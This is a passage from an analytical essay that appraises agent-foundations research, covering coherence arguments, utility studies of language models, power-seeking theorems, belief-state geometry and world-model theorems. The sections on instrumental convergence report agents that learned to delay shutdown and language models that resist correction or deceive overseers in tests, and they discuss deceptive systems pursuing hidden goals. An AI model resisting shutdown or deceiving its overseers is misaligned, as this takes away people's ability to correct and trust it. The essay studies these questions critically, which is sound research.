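Whether a result counts as a success also depends on which rival method it beats. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods on small language models. Those that used the models' internal structure beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which deliberately searches for inputs that produce the rare output, so plain sampling is a weak competitor for rare events. ARC's researchers then moved to simpler networks, as the talk *Low probability estimation* recounts. A critic could call this a retreat from a problem they were failing to solve, while a defender could compare it to Newton's single-planet model and point out that ARC has said how it intends to return to trained networks. ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious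 bet" in *Returning to ARC*, and a method that beat importance sampling on a trained language model would go a long way towards vindicating it.

### Clarification as a success

Many people who work on agent foundations would object that these tests overlook the field's main product, clearer concepts. Before Turing, nobody had said exactly what a procedure was, so mathematicians could not prove that no general procedure solves a certain kind of problem. His definition was an achievement even before anyone built a computer. They may argue that it is premature to ask for predictions if nobody knows what it means for an agent to trust its successor.

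Clarification can be a success, but almost any new definition feels clarifying to the person who wrote it. If that feeling were enough to count as success, a degenerating programme would qualify as well as a progressive one. The feeling therefore needs some outside support.

One good sign is that people can now ask a question whose answer they can check. ARC says it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. The matching sampling principle let it ask whether a given algorithm beats sampling on a given type of network, and it found an answer for random networks. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, by a writer outside ARC, values the principle for this reason and contrasts it with earlier slogans such as "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks".

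A clear concept can also show that an old question had no good answer. Barasz and colleagues observed that no program does best against every opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma where programs can read each other's source code. For any program, one can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Even among programs that act only on proofs about behaviour, if two ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. Calling a program optimal therefore requires specifying which opponents it is likely to meet.

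Agreement between people is another sign, and researchers could measure it. They could describe borderline cases, such as a thermostat, a chess program and a company, and ask people from different fields which are agents and why. They could then teach half the participants a proposed definition and test everyone on new cases. If those who learned the definition agreed more often and also predicted the systems' behaviour better, the definition would have clarified something. If they agreed more but predicted no better, they might only have learned a convention.

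By these standards, work on program cooperation and the sampling target brought some clarification. Work on logical counterfactuals has brought less. Researchers can now say exactly why several definitions fail, but they still have no agreed way to tell whether a new one succeeds.

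## Predictions about how trained systems behave

Outside the field, agent theory is better known for two predictions about AI in general than for programs that cooperate by proof. The first is that more capable systems will act more like maximisers of a consistent utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The second is that most goals would lead a capable system to keep its options open, for example by gathering resources and staying switched on.

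Both forecasts come with theorems, and researchers can now compare the forecasts with how trained language models behave. Whether either one counts as a novel success depends partly on whether a rival explanation predicts the same behavior. The obvious rival is that language models imitate the human writing they learn from. They may behave in some way because people do, or because people write about machines that do.

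### The money pump

The usual argument for the consistency forecast is that inconsistent preferences cost an agent money. Suppose an agent has tea. It prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to exchange any drink for one it prefers.

1. A trader offers cocoa in exchange for the tea and a penny. The agent accepts.
2. The trader offers coffee in exchange for the cocoa and a penny. The agent accepts.
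3. The trader offers tea in exchange for the coffee and a penny. The agent accepts.

The agent now has its tea back and is three pence poorer, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. It does not work on an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and tea to cocoa. A utility function can describe that agent's choices, for example by assigning 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to cocoa.

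In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent can compare any two gambles, has no cycles in its preferences and meets two further conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. People who apply this theorem to AI add that a powerful system will not stay exploitable for long, because it will notice its losses and change its preferences, or because training and competition will remove the inconsistency.

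Elliott Thornley, whose shutdown proposal relies on incomplete preferences, denies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that any theorem supports this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that an agent can compare all its options, and did not show that it will lose money if it can't. For example, an agent might prefer a large tea to a small one but have no preference between either tea and a slice of cake. It could swap the large tea for the cake and then the cake for the small tea, which would leave it worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Nobody can exploit an agent that follows this rule, even though no single utility function represents its preferences.

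Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had earlier raised a different objection, that the theorem rules out too little. If whole histories of the world count as outcomes, one can describe any behaviour as maximising something. Even the agent in the money pump might value the sequence tea, cocoa, coffee, tea. Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* by defending a weaker claim, that an agent has a reason to become more consistent if it cares about ordinary outcomes and can tell that its inconsistencies prevent it from getting some of them.

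Grace's claim is plausible, but it concerns how agents change over time, which the theorem does not address. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the informal premise about reform, training and competition. It does at least meet the requirement that a prediction come before the evidence. By Thornley's account, people in AI safety had been discussing these arguments for about fifteen years by 2023, so the discussion began long before anyone could check them on large language models.

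### Five hundred outcomes and 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct check in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact, and asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the events in both orders, usually ten times each, and used the share of answers favouring an event to measure the strength of the preference.

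They then tried to explain all of a model's answers with one set of utilities. Each outcome has an average utility μ, and the utility on any one occasion varies around that average with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, x wins 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts answers to new pairs, the more the language model resembles an agent with a single, slightly noisy utility function.

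The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce cycles in 25 per cent. The larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

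This looks like a success for the consistency forecast, since the cycles could easily have persisted. Critics objected to the forced choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, which suggests that it had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to say so. GPT-4o consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000, and across many models, averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting other answers. This is a good reply to the objection about option order, but it doesn't address the complaint that answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what a system does while it is working. The museum question has the same limitation, and the 60 per cent figure leaves room for many choices that the model's own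 ranking did not favour.

Imitation is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to credit the theory. People's stated preferences about kayaks and asteroids are mostly free of cycles, so a model that got better at predicting what people write would also give more consistent answers. Several findings in the study fit this explanation well, although the *AI Safety Newsletter #48* of the Center for AI Safety, where most of the researchers worked, presents the results as a challenge to the view that models merely reflect their training data. The utilities of different models grew more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attributed to overlapping training data. They also had a language model answer as various American politicians, and its utilities changed with the politician. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria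 Ocasio-Cortez's and 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. If a model can produce different rankings on request, the consistent ranking it gives by default may also come from a role it has learned to play.

The results on delayed rewards are the most informative. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and some other sum in one to 60 months. A consistent maximiser whose tastes do not change should discount exponentially, reducing a reward's value by the same percentage for each month of delay. People tend to discount hyperbolically, for instance by dividing a sum by 1 + 0.15t, where t is the delay in months. Someone who does this values $110 in a month at about $96 and so prefers $100 now. Offered $100 in twelve months or $110 in thirteen, the same person values them at about $36 and $37 and prefers to wait. Once the twelve months have passed, the preference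 reverses, so a trader can charge the person for switching to the later sum and again for switching back.

As the models got larger, their answers moved closer to the hyperbolic curve and further from the exponential one. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about delays from the present, so they did not observe preference reversals. But if the same curve applies to delays from any later date, the larger models were becoming exploitable in the same way people are. Imitation predicts this trend, which is the opposite of what the money-pump argument predicts.

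### Are the errors systematic or random?

A rival forecast also predated the evidence. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent. He had asked separate groups of people to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence, and those ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he expected harm from AI to look more like industrial accidents or misinformation than like a single system taking control.

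Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts. *Bias* measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* how much the answers scatter around their average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias, and one that picks a different wrong option each time has high variance. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of the total:

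variance / (bias² + variance)

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, but about equally accurate.

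As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks got closer, but their bias (systematic error) fell much faster than their variance (random error).

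The measure can mislead, as these invented figures show:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |

The larger model's answers scatter less, yet it counts as three times as incoherent. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM makes this point with more extreme numbers and asks why a high share of variance should reassure anybody if both kinds of error are tiny. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiment on reasoning length does not establish the conclusion. Even within one question, a long run may be a sign that the model has gone wrong rather than the cause of the scatter. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence"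 covers several mechanisms that need different remedies.

RobertM also complained that the study assumes away deceptive systems that pursue their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people do not want. He is right about the definition, but the bias would appear only if the test gave the system something to gain by deceiving. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe none of the tasks rewarded the wrong thing. They expect that bias could come to dominate as models improve if the training objective is badly specified. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a very capable system would steadily pursue a wrong goal.

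The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated short answers, while Hägele and colleagues measured the variation that averaging removes, mostly in longer tasks. A model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still behave erratically over a hundred steps of programming. But the forecast was about how systems *act*, and the evidence that they are acting more consistently is weak. Defenders can reply that the argument concerns systems far more advanced than those of 2025. That may be true, but then they cannot also count Mazeika and colleagues' questionnaire results as confirmation.

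### Most goals and the off switch

The prediction that AI systems will seek power also predates the mathematics. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that some means are useful for almost any end. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it if it has resources and nobody switches it off. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, set out to prove it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published version 2021). Turner and his coauthors model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. In their main theorem, an agent is optimal if it achieves the highest possible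 average reward over an endless run. Rewards collected along the way don't affect that average, so only the states where the agent ends up matter.

The word "most" has a special meaning here. A reward function's *orbit* is the set of all reward functions that one can produce by shuffling which states get which rewards. Most reward functions favour one result over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first result as strictly favour the second.

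The theorem then compares two sets of long-run behaviours, D and D′, that are available from the same starting state. It makes two assumptions:

- D contains a copy of D′, which means that swapping pairs of states turns D′ into all or part of D.
- The behaviours in D and D′ share no states with any other long-run behaviour that could be the single best one for some reward function.

Under these assumptions, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in D rather than D′. If D also offers something extra that could be uniquely best, the reverse is not true.

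Imagine a robot at a fork in a corridor. If it turns left, its operators switch it off for good. If it turns right, it reaches a hall, where it can enter a library or a workshop and stay there. Let the rewards of the three final states be 1, 2 and 5 in some order.

| Off | Library | Workshop | Best turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Right |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Right |
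| 5 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Turning right is better in four of the six shuffles. With n rooms instead of two, and no ties, it would be better in n out of every n + 1 shuffles. Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an agent can secure from there if it does not yet know which rewards it will care about. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of being in the hall is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

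The proof is correct, but the count depends on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose the description has three off states, in which the corridor is clean, dusty or wet. Three final states then lie to the left and two to the right, so turning left is best in three fifths of the shuffles. The theorem also implies that most reward functions steer an agent away from *any* particular final state, including the library. Being off is special only because an agent that is off can never reach another state.

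The theorem counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, so it does not show how likely any reward function is. Designers do not choose rewards by shuffling, and most rearrangements of a sensible reward function would be useless. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that it may be hard to find ones without the unwanted incentive. They also leave open whether agents that seek power in their sense tend to take power away from others.

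### Turner's doubts and the later evidence

Turner had reservations almost at once, saying on the podcast AXRP in September 2021 that maximising an objective seemed to him "an unnatural or improper frame" for the kind of alignment people want. Turner and Tadepalli begin *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by conceding that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even close to optimal. They extend the result to any decision procedure that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, including optimal and partly random choice.

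This makes the theorem more widely applicable but less informative about agents. If an almost random procedure tends to keep its options open, seeing a system do so is hardly evidence that it is a maximiser.

Turner later raised a more fundamental objection, that his first paper had treated reward as the thing a trained agent wants. In training, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations preceded it, and the resulting system may have some other goal or no particular goal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he also rejected arguments that a trained system will probably be deceptive because there are more deceptive goals than honest ones. Training does not pick goals at random from a list. The same criticism limits what one can infer from his own theorem, which counts reward functions. Hägele and colleagues, on Sohl-Dickstein's side, argue that systems which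 optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems. Their argument has the same weakness, because training does not pick systems at random either.

Thorstad (2024) set out five challenges to the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that the case for an existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which neither Turner's theorem nor the informal defences establish. The robot at the fork illustrates the gap, since it could prefer the hall to the off switch without disempowering humanity.

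Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He defines three strengths of instrumental convergence and several kinds of power, and shows that each kind is to some degree a convergent goal. But in many situations none of these kinds of power gives a ranking of the agent's options (one may bring money and another influence, for instance), so the result predicts nothing. Tarsney expects it to predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, present systems are a poor test, and a good test would require giving an agent a chance of such power, which nobody should want to do.

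The evidence from present systems is thin. Mazeika and colleagues rated outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and compared the ratings with the models' utilities. The utilities were moderately aligned with non-coercive power, but this alignment did not increase with capability. Alignment with coercive power generally fell as models became more capable, although some capable models still scored high. If consistent systems seek power as a means to their goals, and larger models are more consistent, one would expect both figures to rise. But developers train models to give harmless answers, so the decline may show only that this training changes how models answer questionnaires.

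The ordinary agents in the POST grid worlds, which learned to delay shutdown to collect a second coin, are clearer evidence. But the researchers had placed the coin there, so the result shows that agents can learn to delay shutdown when doing so earns more reward, not that most goals would give them a reason to delay it. Researchers have also reported language models that resist correction or deceive their overseers in tests, but these models were trained on many stories and essays in which AI does the same.

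### Whether informal forecasts count

A defender of the formal work can argue that Lakatos appraised programmes rather than single theorems. The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom belong to the same tradition as the theorems and helped motivate them. On this view, a forecast that comes true counts in favour of the whole programme, even if nobody derived it formally.

That is fair to the programme, but it credits the mathematics with no prediction of its own. Bostrom had already predicted, without Turner's theorem, that an agent with goals would prefer to stay switched on. Turner has recalled that he set out to prove instrumental convergence and had to look for definitions that would let him do it. That is legitimate, since mathematicians often work backwards from a result they believe. But because he looked for definitions that would yield the general conclusion, that conclusion cannot also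 be independent support for them. The theorem's contribution is the conditions under which the tendency should hold and those under which it should reverse.

Defenders also have to treat failures and successes alike. When models behave erratically, defenders can reasonably reply that the theorems concern ideal agents and that today's systems fall short of the ideal, but they then have to give the same reply when a model resists being shut down. An informal forecast can count in favour of a formal programme only if the people working in it would have accepted the opposite result as evidence against it, and preferably said so in writing beforehand.

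An experiment could distinguish the theorem's prediction from the slogan that AI resists shutdown. Researchers could train many agents separately on different goals, then place them in a new setting where switching off leads to a restart in any of three rooms, while staying on leads to only one. If all four rooms are equally likely to be the best, three quarters of optimal agents should accept being switched off. With nine rooms behind the restart, nine tenths should accept. Agents that had absorbed a habit of self-preservation from human stories would refuse in both cases.

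## Predictions about what trained networks represent

Imitation of human writing can explain much of how language models behave, but much less about the numbers inside them. If a formal theory predicts what pattern those numbers will form, researchers can look for it and may find that the theory is wrong. The same three conditions for novelty apply: the prediction follows from the formal core, nobody used it to choose the definitions, and rivals had not already made it.

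### Belief states in transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on symbols from artificial sources they understood completely. Each source was a *hidden Markov model*, a machine with a few internal states. At every step it emits a symbol and moves to a state, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

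One of their examples cycles through three states. In state Zero it emits 0, in state One it emits 1, and in state Random it emits either with equal probability. An observer who does not know where the cycle began can only give each state a probability. After each symbol x, Bayes' rule turns the old probabilities b(i) into new ones:

new b(j) = Σᵢ b(i) × Pr(x, j | i) ÷ Pr(x)

Here Pr(x, j | i) is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to j, and Pr(x) is the probability the observer assigned to x before seeing it. The resulting set of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*.

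| Symbols seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The observer gives the next symbol the same odds at the start as after 1, 0, but the belief states differ. After 1, 0, one more symbol will reveal exactly which state the machine is in, whereas at the start it will not.

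Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, implies that an ideal predictor must keep track of belief states, which are probabilities over the possible hidden states of the process it is predicting. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next symbol would do so too. One of their examples is Mess3, a process with three states and three symbols. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each symbol moves every point by its own rule, and applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself.

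Shai and colleagues looked for the fractal in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They took the 64 numbers after the last layer for every possible input and used linear regression to find the weighted sums that best matched the ideal observer's three probabilities. The fractal appeared when they plotted these sums, and it sharpened gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the weights on 20 per cent of the inputs and plotted the other 80 per cent. When they paired inputs with the wrong probabilities, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the pattern from unrelated numbers.

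The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a linear formula converts Mess3's belief states into next-symbol probabilities and back. Any network that predicts well must compute those probabilities, so the fractal could appear even if the network represented nothing else. A second experiment by Shai and colleagues distinguishes representing belief states from representing only next-symbol probabilities. Its source emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Many of the source's 36 belief states share the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31).

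In this experiment, the researchers found the belief states only by combining all the layers, not in the last layer alone. They explain that the last layer needs only information relevant to the next symbol, so the network can drop other distinctions before then. Although this explanation came after the result, it implies that the last layer will lose the distinction between belief states only if they give the same next-symbol probabilities. Other researchers can test this on new sources.

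The prediction does well on the conditions for novelty. The theory determines the fractal in detail, and nobody devised it for transformers. Researchers who search networks for directions that represent concepts would have had no reason to expect a fractal. However, the mathematics proves only what an ideal predictor must know. Shai and colleagues added the hypothesis that a network will store this knowledge in a form that a linear map can read, and their experiments support the mathematics and the hypothesis together.

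### From artificial sources towards ordinary text

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later made the theory more precise by replacing the ideal observer with one that has a transformer's limitations. It describes how attention, the mechanism that combines information from earlier positions, alters the ideal updates. Lakatos admired this kind of step away from an idealisation in Newton's work.

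Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked how a network stores beliefs about several processes at once. They ran five independent processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single symbol from a vocabulary of 432, so the data did not label the five parts. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions. A network that tracked each process separately would need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracked every combination of states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations, whereas the combined form would have needed 135.

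The researchers then added noise so that tracking the processes separately would lose information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training and expanded only later. These numbers could easily have come out differently, so they are a better test than a resemblance between two pictures. However, each process's belief state again corresponds exactly to its next-symbol probabilities. The experiment therefore shows how a network arranges what it tracks, but not whether it tracks more than it needs to predict the next symbol.

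*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that react to each other, where an agent is a machine that receives an input, updates its memory and produces an output. A transformer trained on the exchanges between two such agents stored its beliefs about each one separately, and a linear map recovered them with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the stored belief about one agent with a belief from a different history closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the transformer's original prediction and the ideal prediction for the new belief. Such edits did not work well for some other processes.

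Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that *any* joint process can be described as two agents in feedback. A successful description of this kind is therefore no evidence that the transformer has discovered agents in a richer sense, such as agents with goals. The description matters mainly for how many dimensions a network can save.

All these networks were small, and their training data came from the sources under study. Balcells and colleagues instead used six existing open language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. They prompted the language models with strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that point, linear maps recovered the belief states. The best R² for each combination of source and language model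 was between 0.83 and 0.99.

For two of the four families of sources, the activations revealed more about the belief state than the next-letter probabilities could. When the researchers overwrote the belief state in the later layers, the models shifted towards predictions that fit the new belief. Replacing it with a random belief had no such effect.

This is the most impressive extension, because nobody had trained these models on such sources. But the researchers chose sources that the models could predict well, and even then the models' predictions were typically only about as accurate as a rule that considers the last three to five letters. The researchers also could not establish that the additional information in the belief state affects predictions beyond the next letter.

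Ordinary text is harder because nobody knows what its hidden states are, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden state. A language model wrote text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, treated as a ring. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the direction had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. A new model trained on this text encoded the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents.

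Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the eight directions, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect knowledge of the ring. That difference disappeared in passages before the first change of direction, as the theory implies, since knowing the ring doesn't help until the direction has changed.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for naturally occurring belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. If the model keeps a running probability for each of several possibilities, those probabilities together should predict its next word better than any single feature. Of 13 candidate groups of features, five passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three random groups did. The group that responded best to interventions seems to concern grammatical person, but it passed only one version. Levinson calls the evidence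 preliminary. The prediction is also vaguer here, since the theory does not specify which belief states ordinary text should produce.

Researchers at Simplex, the group Adam Shai belongs to, wrote or supported most of these studies. People with no stake in the theory have replicated little of this work.

### World models inside capable agents

A predictor of symbols has no goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from goals and ask whether an agent can learn to achieve many of them without learning how its environment works. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and engineers have since built versatile agents with no explicit model of the world. Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned one implicitly. They make four main assumptions:

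- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities stay the same over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state, and its choices are not random.
- One can set it goals that consist of up to n steps in order, or that offer a choice between several such sequences.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

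Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that the agent's policy, the rule that turns histories and goals into actions, determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.0075 if it can handle 10,001.

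To extract the estimate, a questioner gives the agent a choice between two goals and sees which one it pursues. In a simplified example, the questioner wants to know how often a lever opens a door. They ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and aim for either at most 30 openings or more than 30, showing its choice by its first action. A capable agent will aim for whichever outcome is more likely. The questioner then raises the threshold until the agent switches from the higher range to the lower. If it switches at about 42, the lever opens the door about 42 per cent of the time.

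The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent does not need a world model, and even an optimal policy may contain no information about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could achieve longer goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about success rates, but the method still worked because their average failure rate was low. This result goes somewhat beyond what the theorem guarantees, although an environment with 20 states is very small.

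The error bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If P is 0.001, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 as before, the error could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the conditions without having learned about an unlikely catastrophe. The theorem also makes the unrealistic assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this assumption. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan. It also does not show where in a network to find the model.

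A critic could say that the result is almost built in, because an agent practically has to judge which outcome is likelier to handle the either-or goals well. But comparison with an older result shows that the definitions matter. People often cite the "good regulator" theorem of 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is not random. Even a controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a model. Their own definition rules this out by requiring accurate predictions, and it led to a working algorithm, so it meets the standards for a fruitful repair.

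Researchers had already found signs of world models in networks that had no explicit one, so the general claim was not new. The theorem adds the error bound, the connection with long goals and the exception for short-sighted agents.

### Concepts that two agents can share

John Wentworth's natural-abstractions agenda also concerns what different learners have in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations by a hidden variable, but the two variables may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. The answer depends on two conditions:

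- **Mediation.** Once one knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to determine the variable.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other. The bias of a loaded die satisfies mediation for two rolls but not redundancy, because a single roll is not enough to determine the bias.

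The theorem assumes that both agents' variables satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. The argument is short:

1. Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it contains all the information that they share.
2. If each observation determines Alice's variable, that variable is part of the shared information. Bob's variable therefore determines it.
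3. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, or X₂, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must be a function of both, which is the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version in which the conditions hold only approximately. This is important because interesting natural latents are rarely exact.

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that separately trained networks represent things in similar ways, including a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, but they present it as a reason to look for a theorem, not as confirmation of this theory. They describe convergence as apparently the default outcome in practice, and a fact that was already expected cannot count as a novel prediction in Lakatos's original sense. Worrall's rule is more favourable, because the theory's two conditions come from the demand for guaranteed translation and not from measurements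 of networks.

Even under Worrall's rule, the theorem does not predict convergence. It identifies which variables will translate if both agents already make the same predictions, but it does not imply that networks will learn any natural latents. The function that translates Bob's variable into Alice's could also be too complicated for anyone to find. Convergence would be easy to explain without the theorem, since networks with similar designs and training data might well end up alike.

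Findings about belief states suggest that networks agree in more cases than the theorem can explain. A belief state mediates between past and future symbols, but the future symbols do not determine it, so it is not generally a natural latent for the two. Balcells and colleagues still recovered the same belief states from models made by three different companies. The theorem allows this, because it only rules out a guarantee of agreement in such cases. The guarantee fails because Bob could use the future itself as his variable, which a network cannot do before it receives the next symbol. Agreement between networks is therefore not by itself a sign of natural latents.

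A better test would use data with two kinds of hidden variable that are equally useful for prediction, only one of which satisfies redundancy. If networks of different designs trained on this data agreed much more closely about the redundant kind, that would support the theory. If they agreed equally about both, the theorem would still be true but would not explain their agreement.

### Stages in training

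The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which deals with how a network changes as it learns. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a measure of its errors. Near a good setting of the parameters, there are usually many changes that hardly affect the loss. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters, and a lower λ means a simpler solution. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. With two parameters, x and y, a loss of x² + y² gives λ = 1, while a loss of x² gives λ = ½, because y can vary without changing the loss.

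For a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples, the theory scores each region of parameter settings approximately by

n × loss + λ log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest score. With few examples it tends towards simple solutions, and as the number of examples grows it should jump to more complex ones that fit better.

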